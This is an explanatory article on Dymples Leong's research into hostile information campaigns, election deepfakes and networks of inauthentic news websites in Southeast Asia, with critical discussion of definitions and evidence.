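# Dymples Leong on generative AI, disinformation and influence operations in Southeast Asia

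## Who Dymples Leong is and what counts as a hostile information campaign

Dymples Leong is a researcher who studies disinformation, influence campaigns and social media at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) in Singapore. CENS is part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. Leong writes about deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered with AI to appear real), election interference, and websites that pose as local news outlets. Most of her detailed evidence concerns Singapore, and much of her writing uses a Singapore government term, "hostile information campaign".

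Disinformation is false information spread in order to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape the opinions or decisions of a target public, often with its source hidden. In a hostile information campaign (HIC), which is a narrower category, malign actors use information covertly or in a coordinated way to manipulate public sentiment and harm national interests. A foreign tourist board's advertising drive fits the wide definition of an influence operation, but nobody would call it a hostile information campaign, although it is hard to say exactly what makes the difference.

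### Career and publications

Leong holds a business degree in marketing and management from the University of Newcastle in Australia. In early 2020 she was a Senior Analyst at CENS, working on behavioural insights (the use of psychology in policymaking), strategic communications, social media and online radicalisation. RSIS later described her research as also covering disinformation and influence campaigns, and by then she was an Associate Research Fellow. RSIS's *Centre Staff* page still listed her in that post in July 2026, with Benjamin Ang, her frequent co-author, as head of the centre. Besides policy reports, she has written for outlets including Channel NewsAsia, The Straits Times, The Diplomat and East Asia Forum.

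Leong was the sole author of one of the longer works, *Securing Elections and Beyond* (Leong, 2020), which RSIS published on 25 March 2020. It uses Canada's 2019 federal election as a case study in foreign interference and draws lessons for Singapore. *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* (Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues, 2020) appeared a day later, with Leong named fourth of six authors, and proposed the framework on which Leong's later work relies. Ang and Leong (2024) applied that framework to two groups of websites, the Haixun and SeaPRwire networks, in *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns*. Neither joint report identifies which passages Leong wrote.

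### The DRUMS conference reports

Leong has also edited reports of the conference on false and manipulative information that CENS has held every year since 2017 (Tan, Prada and colleagues, 2025, *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024*). She edited the 2023 report with Xue Zhang and the 2024 and 2025 reports with Gulizar Haciyakupoglu, and was one of the note-takers in 2024. The reports are easy to misquote because they summarise what invited speakers said. *CENS Workshop on DRUMS 2023* (Hemrajani, Tan and colleagues) includes a notice that participants neither reviewed nor approved the text. A sentence in one of these reports is therefore a note-taker's version of a speaker's view, not evidence of what Leong thinks.

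The latest of them, RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (July 2026), covers an October 2025 meeting of 13 speakers and 230 participants. Much of it concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Clint Watts, general manager of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, described "AI-first actors", who design influence operations around such tools from the start and make content for companies, political groups and states. He thought AI made propaganda easy to produce in bulk, but that it was hard to make convincing. Fake audio had been more effective than other formats, and it needs less training data and computing power. People were less likely to fall for an imitation of someone familiar, and more likely to believe one that reached them in private, with nobody to check it with.

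Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore presented a survey in which one in three respondents said they regularly came across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to Singapore's 2025 general election. Soon offered three possible reasons why the share was not higher: campaigners may have held back, a 2024 law on online election advertising may have deterred them, or some fakes may have been so realistic that voters did not notice them. In the last case, the true share may be higher, because respondents could report only the fakes they recognised.

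### The 2020 framework

Abdul Rahman and colleagues wanted to separate ordinary dealings between countries from conduct that a state will not tolerate, because governments across the world were accusing one another of interference, the accused usually denied it, and the evidence was often unclear. Singapore had its own reasons for concern. Its population was multiracial, multireligious and highly connected online, and a parliamentary committee had named the country as a continuing target of hostile information campaigns. The researchers use five ideas to sort foreign activity, which the table sets out in simplified form.

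| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | The ability to shape what people in another country prefer | The widest term, covering everything below |
| Soft power | Influence through appeal and attraction, without coercion | Films, foreign aid, trade, open ties between universities |
| Open information | Persuasion whose source is plain to see | Foreign-owned television channels, open advertising, signed opinion pieces, officials' public statements |
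| Foreign interference | Hostile, covert and deceptive action to disrupt a country's politics and policies | Secret funding of politicians, hacking and leaking a campaign's data |
| Hostile information campaign | Interference that works through information | Disinformation, stories planted through proxies, fake accounts posing as locals |

The authors do not regard influence as bad in itself, and note that Singapore seeks it abroad as other countries do. Soft power turns into interference when somebody exploits the relationships it has built. Their example is Huang Jing, a professor at a Singapore school of public policy whom the government expelled in 2017. A foreign academic can have good contacts without doing anything wrong, but the Ministry of Home Affairs concluded that Huang had worked with foreign intelligence operatives, recruited others and used his position to push another country's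 agenda.

An act counts as a hostile information campaign if it is deliberate, covert and deceptive, and aims, with hostile intent, to disrupt the target's politics and policies. Its content does not have to be false. Abdul Rahman and colleagues say explicitly that these campaigns go beyond disinformation. A crowd of fake accounts can qualify by creating the illusion of widespread public feeling, even if every post is true or merely an opinion. Conversely, a man who invents a rumour about a minister and posts it under his own name has spread disinformation without running a hostile information campaign.

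The definitions are less consistent about coordination. In the 2020 wording, a state's covert and deceptive use of information is intolerable, "especially" when it is coordinated, so coordination makes the conduct worse but is not required. Summarising the same framework four years later, Ang and Leong write of "deliberate, deceptive, and coordinated actions", as if all three were required, and omit "covert" from that sentence. They then quote a definition from another CENS report, *Foreign Interference in Domestic Politics* by Cheong, Neubronner and Ramakrishna (2020), which covers "covert or coordinated attempts by malign actors", so either feature is enough.

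The three versions also differ on who can conduct a hostile information campaign. The 2020 passage on these campaigns refers to "another state", although the same authors' definition of interference includes non-state actors. The phrase "malign actors" does not even require a foreign actor. This matters in Southeast Asia, where much of the manipulation is domestic. Abdul Rahman and colleagues mention the Indonesian "buzzers", paid operators of multiple fake accounts, whom both presidential camps allegedly employed before the 2019 election. The 2020 wording excludes the buzzers, but the definition that Ang and Leong quote could include them.

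### Trying the definition on three invented cases

If an ambassador writes an opinion piece for a Singapore newspaper, under their own name and title, urging the government to drop a policy that the ambassador's country dislikes, that is clearly open information. The piece is deliberate and meant to change policy, but it is not covert and deceives nobody. The framework lists signed commentary by foreigners among the things that most states tolerate.

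The line between diplomacy and interference is clear only as long as openness decides the matter. Among their cases of diplomats accused of interference, Abdul Rahman and colleagues include Huang Huikang, China's ambassador to Malaysia. In 2015, at a time of racial tension, he told Malaysian citizens of Chinese descent in Kuala Lumpur's Chinatown that China would "not sit idly by" if anyone infringed its interests or the rights of its citizens. The Chinese government later apologised. Huang spoke in public, so his remark should not count as interference under their own definition, which requires covertness. Under the looser "covert or coordinated" wording, ten embassies that agreed to publish similar pieces in the same week would count as coordinated, and only the words "malign" and "harm" would exclude them.

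A news website in Singapore might look independent but be funded by a foreign ministry, which pays through front companies and tells the editors what line to follow. The purpose of this arrangement is to hide the ministry's role. Singapore has had a similar case. In 1964 the businessman Aw Kow took a large loan from officials of a Communist intelligence service in Hong Kong to start an English-language daily, the Eastern Sun, and agreed in return that the paper would follow principles set by the foreign state. Aw admitted this, the editorial staff resigned and the paper closed.

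The framework gives a firm answer when there is a confession. Otherwise somebody has to trace the money, and until then readers can't tell a covertly funded outlet from an honest one with the same opinions. Reuters reported in 2015 that China Radio International was secretly backing at least 33 radio stations in 14 countries, including Thailand, which broadcast positive news about China. It is not obvious what positive coverage disrupts. Abdul Rahman and colleagues still classify it as interference, which suggests that they consider hidden state control of a news outlet almost sufficient. In 2020 they treated covert media funding as a separate tactic alongside hostile information campaigns, but by 2024 Ang and Leong counted it as one of the activities that make up such a campaign.

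The hardest of the three is a foreign publicity company that owns a string of websites with local-sounding names and, for a fee, will place an article on all of them for any client. One client might be a watchmaker, and another a government office that wants to discredit a neighbour's defence policy. Both campaigns involve deception and coordination, because the sites deceive readers about where they come from and carry identical articles by design. The campaigns differ in purpose, which comes from the client, while the company may want only its fee.

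An outsider can find out when someone registered the domain names and which server holds the pictures, but can't see the contract between the company and its client. Ang and Leong had this problem with the Haixun and SeaPRwire sites, which ran commercial press releases beside political articles. They concluded that it was difficult to tell whether the aim was political, commercial or both. They therefore wrote about risk, describing networks that a hostile client could hire or co-opt, for example around an election, without declaring that a campaign was under way. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, though it means that the definition applies only to particular uses of such a network and not to the network itself.

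Intent can be just as hard to determine when no company is involved. In June 2026 the Singapore authorities blocked 14 online posts that targeted the country's Indian community. Zachariah (2026), in *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, attributed posts disparaging Singapore, its politicians and its minorities to independent content creators in China. Fang (2026), in *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present*, found the origins and motive of posts attacking Singaporean society hard to discern. Readers can see that a post is inflammatory, but not whether its author acted out of conviction, for advertising money or at an official's request. Of these, only the official's request would make the post a hostile information campaign under the strict 2020 wording.

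Some researchers try to get round this by judging behaviour rather than the message. Hemrajani and colleagues record that Una Bērzina-Čerenkova of Riga Stradins University recommended a European approach of this kind, known as foreign information manipulation and interference, at the 2023 conference. It helps with fake accounts and copied articles, which leave traces. But even in Bērzina-Čerenkova's outline, the analyst begins by asking whether there is malign intent.

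### Who decides what harms the nation

If outsiders cannot see intent, someone has to infer it, usually the government that feels attacked. Abdul Rahman and colleagues report that political activists fear governments will use foreign interference as a pretext to target dissent at home, smear local campaigners and detain opposition members. They cite Function 8, a Singapore civil society group, which called the talk of foreign interference a "time tested tactic" that comes before clampdowns.

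The definitions leave room for the worry. "National interests" has no fixed meaning, and a government can easily count its own policies, or its hold on office, among them. "Disrupting politics and policies" is hardly more precise, since every opposition party hopes to do that. Two of the authors' historical cases show how close alleged interference can be to ordinary politics. In 1987, a US diplomat urged several Singapore lawyers to stand for election against the government. In 1971, The Singapore Herald, which had a Malaysian diplomat among its main investors, lost its licence after the authorities accused it of stirring up feeling against national service. Citizens also stand for election and criticise conscription without any foreign help. These acts count as interference only when foreigners are involved, and in both cases it was the government that identified the foreign involvement.

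The critics found support on one of the centre's own panels in 2023, where speakers observed, according to Hemrajani and colleagues, that politicians around the world use measures against disinformation as a rhetorical weapon to discredit media scrutiny and attack opponents.

The framework does address this objection, acknowledging that the definitions are fluid and that one nation's interference is another's normal business. It warns that calling too many things interference can damage relations between states, hurt trade and lead citizens to "(mis)interpret" their government's actions as restrictions on free speech. Too lax an approach also has drawbacks, as when a country fails to ban foreign donations to political parties. The framework recommends that each state draw clear red lines in advance, so that foreigners and citizens know where the lines are. RSIS's *Countermeasures Against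 Foreign Interference*, a companion report, cautions the defending state not to confuse a foreign entity's legitimate activity with interference.

Published red lines would help a lot with the funding cases, because a ban on foreign donations applies to everyone and a court can check whether money changed hands without judging anyone's intent. They would help less with speech, where the line has to refer to hostility or harm and somebody must decide whether an article crosses it. The bracketed "(mis)" also implies that the complaint about free speech is mainly a misunderstanding to avoid, while the activists argue that it may sometimes be correct. Abdul Rahman and colleagues leave the state to both draw and police the lines, and they propose no outside body that a wrongly accused person could turn to.

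## Deepfakes in elections

Whether a politician spoke the words in a recording is a question of fact, so deepfakes look like an easier subject than hostile information campaigns, where someone must judge whether a critical article harms a country. Leong's writing on deepfakes deals mostly with influence operations and the companies that sell the technology, and only a small part of it covers elections.

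### What Leong has argued

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation in Asia*, a chapter in Filimowicz's Routledge collection *Deep Fakes* (2022), Leong singles out Asia as a place where deepfake disinformation is a particular concern because its populations are multi-ethnic and multi-religious. She also covers shallowfakes, which are recordings misleadingly cut, slowed down or relabelled with ordinary editing tools. AI adds little danger where a shallowfake would mislead people equally well.

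A year later, Leong (2023) wrote about the market for deepfake technology in *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia*. The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, begins with Wolf News, a fictional broadcaster whose AI-generated newsreaders promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. The research company Graphika first observed the videos in late 2022. Their makers had used a commercial service from Synthesia, a company that supplies lifelike avatars, instead of building their own technology.

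Companies sell realistic avatars mainly for entertainment, staff training and customer videos, but a propagandist can buy the same product. Leong predicts that as the quality rises, other companies may specialise in deepfakes for hire and offer clients, state-backed or not, a full set of tools for a disinformation campaign. Language models can write the scripts. A government or party that wants a deepfake could then buy one without having the technical skill to make it.

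Wolf News is weak evidence that such videos persuade anyone, as Leong acknowledges. The newsreaders moved jerkily, the English scripts were full of mistakes, and the campaign relied on fake accounts that reached very few people. But the campaign shows that a propagandist could already buy the technology.

Leong has a stronger case where the fake only has to pass unnoticed. A cluster of 14 fake Twitter accounts with AI-generated profile pictures promoted Chinese 5G equipment in Belgium. Operators of such accounts used to steal photographs of real people, which an investigator could trace, but a generated face has no original to find. The portrait doesn't have to persuade anyone, and it helps the operator even if the posts are clumsy.

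Leong's one electoral case comes from India. Before the 2020 assembly election in Delhi, manipulated videos of Manoj Tiwari, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) there, went out to 5,700 WhatsApp groups and reached around 15 million people. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because WhatsApp then limited a group to 256 members. Even if all 5,700 groups were full, they would have held fewer than 1.5 million people, and the others could have seen the videos only through forwarding. Tiwari's own party commissioned the videos, which showed him addressing voters in English and in Haryanvi, a regional language. The BJP won eight of the 70 seats.

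According to the National Library Board's *RTBS Hot Topic*, Leong also wrote a commentary for the broadcaster CNA in January 2024 about a deepfake of Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister. Lee had warned a few weeks earlier about fake videos that showed him promoting investment scams, so the immediate danger was fraud.

A September 2024 piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, deals directly with elections. It is about Taylor Swift and AI-generated images. RSIS's *Centre Staff Publications* lists the piece among the work of Leong's centre but names no author, so its claims should not be credited to her.

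### Deception, doubt and open use

The Lowy article adds two premises missing from Leong's 2023 article: deepfakes can keep people from voting as well as change how they vote, and the spread of fakes makes people doubt genuine recordings. The second needs separate treatment because it describes a harm that can occur without any deepfake.

A deepfake affects an election only if some voters take it for real and then act differently. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common. For example, a minister caught on tape can say that AI made the recording, and benefits if enough people believe this or are left unsure.

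Parties also use AI openly, in cartoons, songs and videos that no viewer would mistake for a real event. Like any advertising, this material may win votes. Counts of "AI in elections" often include it with the fakes, which makes deception look more common than it is.

### The best-known cases

The clearest attempt to keep voters at home was in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the Democratic primary, thousands of people received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. The man who made the recording said that Kramer paid him $150 and that the work took less than 20 minutes, which supports the premise that deepfakes are cheap to make.

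The premise about turnout has less support. Biden won the primary comfortably even though supporters had to write in his name. Some people may still have stayed at home, but the result cannot show how many. Kramer's calls also relied on an old technique, displaying the telephone number of a former state party leader.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio clip began to spread. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said the clip was fake. Slovakia bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, which made a public rebuttal harder. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer party by 18% to 23%.

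The case shows that a fake can reach voters when there is little time to answer it, but not that the clip decided the election. Smer had led most polls during the year, and five points is a wide margin for a single recording to produce in two days.

In Indonesia, a deputy chairman of Golkar, the party that had supported the dictator Suharto through three decades of rule, posted a video in January 2024 in which Suharto asked people to vote for its candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought that he had recorded it. The video drew more than 4.7 million views on X. Golkar's share of the vote rose from 12% in 2019 to 15% in 2024, but the party had many other advantages, including a place in the winning presidential candidate's coalition.

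That candidate, Prabowo Subianto, used AI just as openly. His campaign presented the former general, whom human rights groups accuse of abuses, as a chubby, cheerful cartoon made with AI. If the cartoon helped him, it did so by making him likeable and drawing attention away from his record. A law against deceptive recordings would not have stopped it, because it contained no false claims about events.

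In Gabon, the disputed video was genuine. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed out of public view for weeks. When he gave a New Year address, he looked so stiff that some opponents suspected a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Later forensic tests of the video found no sign of manipulation.

The Lowy Institute article attributes the attempted coup to misinformation about the alleged deepfake, which is more than the evidence supports. The officer who announced the coup on the radio said the address had reinforced doubts about the president's ability to do his job, but a real video of a sick man could raise the same doubts. The case is better evidence that people become suspicious when a government tells them too little about a president's health. It is not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because nobody escaped blame by calling a real recording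 fake.

A dispute in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu fits the term better. In 2023 its finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, said that two audio clips in which he seemed to criticise his own party were fabricated. Experts who examined them for the news site Rest of World judged the second clip authentic. Despite his denial, the state's chief minister moved him to another ministry within weeks of the leak.

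Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some also saw the politician's claim that the story was false. These claims raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective among those who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before anyone could make realistic AI video cheaply, and people may since have become more willing to believe a politician who calls a video fake.

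### How far fakes sway voters

Before 2024, when more than half of the world's population lived in countries with major elections, many commentators predicted what *Generative Propaganda* (2025) calls a "deepfake deluge". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, checked the prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They took every case from the magazine WIRED's project on AI in that year's elections, identified its purpose, and estimated the cost of making similar content without AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator or editing a real clip.

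This weakens but does not refute the premise about cost. Deepfakes are cheap to make, but so were older forms of disinformation, and a campaign that wanted to lie could already do so. However, the sample includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it would miss any undetected fakes.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a literature review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that more false content does not mean that people see or believe more of it, because attention is limited and most people see little misinformation to begin with. Political messages of any kind seldom change many votes, since people choose largely based on party loyalty, the economy and other things that a video can hardly alter. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers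 identified around major elections in 2024. That figure excludes private messages, where Watts thought people were most likely to believe a fake.

*Generative Propaganda* is based on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and with Indian creators of such material, including influencers and political consultants. The creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Interviewees in Taiwan were more concerned that propagandists would make certain opinions look more common than they were. AI helped mainly by saving labour, for instance in translating a message or turning text into video, and by making posts harder to detect.

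The study sorts uses of AI by whether the AI is hidden or obvious and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. The Tiwari and Suharto videos are both promotional, but the AI is hidden in the former and obvious in the latter. Only clips like the Slovak one, which hide the AI and attack someone, match what most people fear from a deepfake. Interviews cannot measure how many votes these methods change, and creators have a reason to describe their work as harmless. The finding about labour is still important because it suggests that counting convincing fakes misses much of how AI helps propagandists.

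Craig Holman of the American advocacy group Public Citizen told TIME in September 2024 that the reassuring studies were out of date because they had relied on older AI tools. He pointed to a Northwestern University database of hundreds of political deepfakes, many of which had caused harm. Those harms do not prove that deepfakes affected votes, but Holman was right that the tools matter. Realistic video has become much easier to make since 2024, and any experiment that used clumsy fakes is weak evidence about the effects of convincing ones. His objection is weaker against the argument that voters are hard to persuade, because that argument does not depend on viewers spotting the fake.

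Deepfakes might also distort memory. A 2025 publication by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organisations, cites *Synthetic Human Memories* by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), who tested 200 people. Participants looked at a set of photographs and later saw either the same images or versions that AI had edited or animated. Those who saw AI-made videos of edited images reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals. The experiment did not involve an election, and misremembering a detail is very different from changing a vote. But it suggests that asking people whether they believed a clip may miss part of its effect.

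### Singapore and the Philippines in 2025

Political deepfakes had circulated in Singapore before its general election of 3 May 2025. In June 2024, two deepfake TikTok videos showed Lee, by then senior minister, commenting on US-China relations and the South China Sea. They drew more than 190,000 views before their removal, according to the AI Incident Database (*Incident 988*). Such a fake could cause diplomatic trouble even if no voter cared about it, because it attributes a foreign policy to the government.

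*Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?* (Siew, 2025) describes clips that circulated before the election. In one, Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, climbs out of his grave. As with Suharto, no one would take it for a recording. In another, the opposition leader Chee Soon Juan gestures angrily at Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and the two square up to each other. That clip could have misled people, since both men are alive and are political opponents.

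Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, reported that more than 20 fake accounts had appeared on Facebook and Instagram around the start of the campaign, many with AI-generated pictures that made them look like Singaporeans. Their posts often attacked candidates with false or negative claims. Leong described this use of AI-generated faces in 2023, but the report does not show who ran the accounts or how many voters they reached.

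Singapore had banned realistic fakes of candidates during elections, but Soon's survey could not show how much difference the ban made. In the campaign's best-known foreign intervention, two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean posted on Facebook under their own names and did not need AI. The authorities ordered Meta to block those posts.

In the Philippines, which held midterm elections nine days after Singapore's vote, fake accounts again attracted more attention than fake recordings. Reuters reported in April 2025 that such accounts had praised former president Rodrigo Duterte and were now targeting the election. Fake accounts can spread opinions and genuine clips as well as deepfakes, so their presence is weak evidence of how much of the content was AI-made.

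### The videos of 2026

In May 2026, AI-made videos circulated that called Singapore ungrateful to China. The next month, Tan (2026) traced the appeal of viral Chinese videos about the country to a mixture of respect, frustration and disdain in the commentary *Why Singapore has become a target on the Chinese internet*. Such videos have a ready audience in China even if no one in Singapore watches them.

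Deepfakes also earn money. *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* (Kok and Yew, 2026) quotes industry observers as saying that independent Chinese creators are mainly in business for profit, and that sensational stories about foreign countries bring high rewards at low risk. For creators paid by the click, cheap production may matter more than realism, because a video can cover its costs without persuading anyone.

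Hamzah's *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space* (2026) reported that by July the authorities were watching a growing amount of fake and AI-generated content. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) identified about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had drawn more than 3 million views. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described videos that used the likeness of the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed praise of Singapore with falsehoods, and had over 1 million views.

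The TikTok videos averaged roughly 6,000 views each and the Jack Ma videos roughly 4,000, compared with about 95,000 for each of the two fakes of Lee in 2024. The newer producers seem to rely on making many videos, which fits Leong's expectation that commercial tools would make deepfakes routine. These view counts don't show how many viewers were Singaporean voters, and a view may last only a few seconds.

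## Websites that pose as local news

An inauthentic news site presents itself as an independent or local outlet and hides who runs it or from where. It can mislead people about its origin even if every article on it is accurate. Leong's most detailed work concerns such sites. She and Ang published two reports on them in October 2024, one on the Haixun and SeaPRwire networks and the other mainly on a single site, Alamak.io, whose owner they could not find. Both reports rely on open-source investigation, which uses publicly available records such as domain registrations, server addresses and company registers.

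### The Haixun network

Ang and Leong started with five sites: Zaobaodaily, Singaporeinfomap, Jakartapost, Malaydaily and Turkishdaily. Most of the names resemble those of real newspapers. Zaobaodaily, for instance, adds "daily" to the web address of Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's largest Chinese-language daily. Ang and Leong couldn't tell from the names who had chosen them, so they looked for technical links between the sites.

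The registration dates fall into two groups. Someone registered Turkishdaily on 28 December 2019 and both Malaydaily and Jakartapost six days later. Zaobaodaily and Singaporeinfomap followed on 30 June 2020. Two names registered on the same day may well have the same buyer, but many people register domains every day, and the dates don't connect the earlier group with the later one. 30 June was also nomination day for Singapore's 2020 general election, but Ang and Leong found no evidence that anyone had chosen it for that reason.

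All five domain names led to one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and it appeared to belong to a server in Hong Kong. A shared address is weak evidence on its own that the sites are connected, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same server. When Ang and Leong listed the sites at that address, they found four of the five. Zaobaodaily was missing, but two of its subdomains (sections of a site with their own prefix) were there. Normally only the holder of a domain can create subdomains, so this still ties Zaobaodaily to the server, though less directly.

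One of the other sites at that address was a subdomain of Newzealandgazette, which the American cybersecurity firm Mandiant had already linked to Shanghai Haixun Technology, a public relations company. A menu link on one of Zaobaodaily's subdomains also led to a site with Haixun in its name.

In *Pro-PRC “HaiEnergy” Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm*, Mandiant's researchers Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra (2022) described 72 inauthentic news sites publishing in 11 languages. All of them displayed images or videos stored on one server, whose registration record lists Haixun. Ang and Leong found that sites in their group loaded images from the same server. This is a better clue than a shared address, because whoever builds a page has to put the image link there. It proves that the sites used the company's files, but not that the company owned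 the sites, since a customer or even a stranger can embed a picture from somebody else's server. None of the five sites is on Mandiant's list, so Ang and Leong extended the earlier finding.

They also found spreadsheets listing the websites that used content from Haixun's image server and a second one, including Zaobaodaily and Singaporeinfomap. A site that had only copied an image would be unlikely to appear in these spreadsheets, so they suggest a business relationship, at least for those two sites. Haixun also advertised a package for placing articles in Southeast Asia. Company records name one man as Haixun's shareholder, legal representative and manager, and the same name appears in domain records. Ang and Leong treat the match as circumstantial because it depends on the registration details being accurate.

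Finally, the sites carried nearly identical articles, many of them in Chinese or in what looked like poor translations from Chinese. The duplication shows a common source, but newspapers everywhere also run the same agency reports. Together with the image server and the spreadsheets, the duplication makes it implausible that the sites were independent local newsrooms.

Haixun's own intentions are less clear. The HaiEnergy sites had spread apparently forged letters to discredit Adrian Zenz, an anthropologist known for research on Xinjiang, but Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra could not establish whether Haixun knew about the campaign. The campaign's political posts gained little attention beyond its own accounts. A year later, Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023), in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*, reported evidence of commissioned protests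 in Washington. According to The Record's *Pro-China influence campaign allegedly financed staged protests in Washington*, Haixun's clients included Chinese police and government agencies, but it was unclear whether the state was paying for this work.

### The SeaPRwire sites

SeaPRwire distributes press releases, mostly in Asia. Ang and Leong list four of its sites in their summary: Todayinsg, Singapuranow, Lioncitylife and Singdaopr. Their detailed search begins with Todayinsg and two other sites, Voasg and Singaporeera. All three were created on 16 June 2022 and shared an IP address. Records also connected them to a second IP address, where the search found the other three sites listed in the summary.

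Shared addresses matter less here because SeaPRwire hardly hides the connection. The home pages of Todayinsg, Voasg and Singaporeera state that they belong to SeaPRwire's media network, and a partner company, Asia Presswire, offers clients placement on Lioncitylife and Singdaopr by name. The evidence for Singapuranow is thinner. It shared an address with the others, and its articles came from SeaPRwire.

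It is harder to say who is behind SeaPRwire. Its website lists a location in Singapore, but Ang and Leong found no business of that name in the country's company register. Its advertisement on the freelance marketplace Fiverr lists its location as China, and online sources name two different people as chief operating officer. A company can operate in Singapore under a name other than its registered one, so the missing entry is suspicious but doesn't prove that the company is foreign.

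Ang and Leong also point to SeaPRwire's partnership with Times Newswire, a press release service. Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) exposed at least 123 websites, operated from China, that posed as local outlets in 30 countries. Most of them reposted material from Times Newswire. A month after Ang and Leong's report, Google named Times Newswire and Haixun among four firms running networks of inauthentic news sites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*. This strengthens the case against Times Newswire but reveals little about SeaPRwire, since a distributor of press releases may do business with many such services.

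### Mostly advertising, with few readers

Commercial material, such as company press releases, made up 64% of the content on Malaydaily and 74% on Singaporeera. These figures cover one site from each network, so the share on the other sites may differ.

The political articles included one on Singaporeinfomap alleging that the United States was influencing Malaysian activists over Xinjiang to damage Malaysia's relations with China. Mandiant interpreted similar articles as a campaign. Ang and Leong offer another explanation, that a Shanghai company needing cheap news would naturally copy Chinese state media in bulk, including its political content. They do not say which explanation they favour.

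In *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore*, a commentary published the same month, Ang and Leong (2024) said they had not detected any use of the networks in a hostile information campaign against the country. They compared the sites to stores of "digital ammunition" for later use. The sites had little traffic, but they may be useful even if few people read them. One commercial client, a cryptocurrency business, boasted of coverage in more than a hundred news articles worldwide, when in fact a hundred sites in one network had replicated a single story. The business could show customers the articles whether or not anybody had read them. A foreign government could similarly quote an article from an apparent Singapore newspaper to its own citizens as the view of Singaporeans.

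### How information laundering works

Information laundering means passing a false or slanted story through intermediaries to hide its origin and give it credibility. In *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy*, Ang and Leong (2024) base their account of it largely on a 2021 study of the "24 Group", a collection of websites with vague names that suggest a country or topic.

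The operator begins by copying harmless articles from public sources, which saves the cost of hiring writers. Because nothing on the site looks suspicious, search engines index it like a real news outlet. The operator can then plant one piece of disinformation among the harmless articles. News aggregators or social media users may pass it on, so later readers get it from someone other than the original publisher. Fake accounts can speed this up by posting the link many times. Ang and Leong think even a site with fewer than 50,000 visits a month, too small for the mainstream media to notice, could quickly become useful in this way.

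There is good evidence for parts of the process. Yala News, a website aimed at the Middle East, published articles from the Russian state outlet Sputnik while disguising where they came from. Another Russian operation copied the appearance of newspapers such as The Guardian and Der Spiegel on more than 60 websites and used 1,600 fake Facebook accounts to spread the links. That operation skipped the slow build-up of harmless articles because it borrowed the reputations of real newspapers. Ang and Leong did not find a site that had gone through the whole process in Singapore.

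Domestic groups can also run these sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 1,202 sites in the United States in 2022 that partisan groups funded and presented as independent local news. One right-wing group ran 1,079 of them.

### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI is most useful at the beginning of this process, when the operator needs hundreds of harmless articles. It saves little money, because copying articles is already free, but it can make the network harder to detect. Duplicated articles were one of the clues in the Haixun case, and a language model can rewrite the same report differently for every site. Ang and Leong warn that network owners could use AI to produce varied and convincing content, but they documented mostly copying on the Haixun and SeaPRwire sites.

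AI can also generate profile photos and comments for the fake accounts that spread the planted story. It helps less with writing the story itself, because a person can write a single article in an afternoon. Search engines index a site whether or not AI wrote its articles.

Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes a network, very likely based in China, whose operators used AI to make logos and to write text for different audiences. The network's social media accounts attracted no organic following. AI made the sites cheaper to produce, but the operators still had to find readers.

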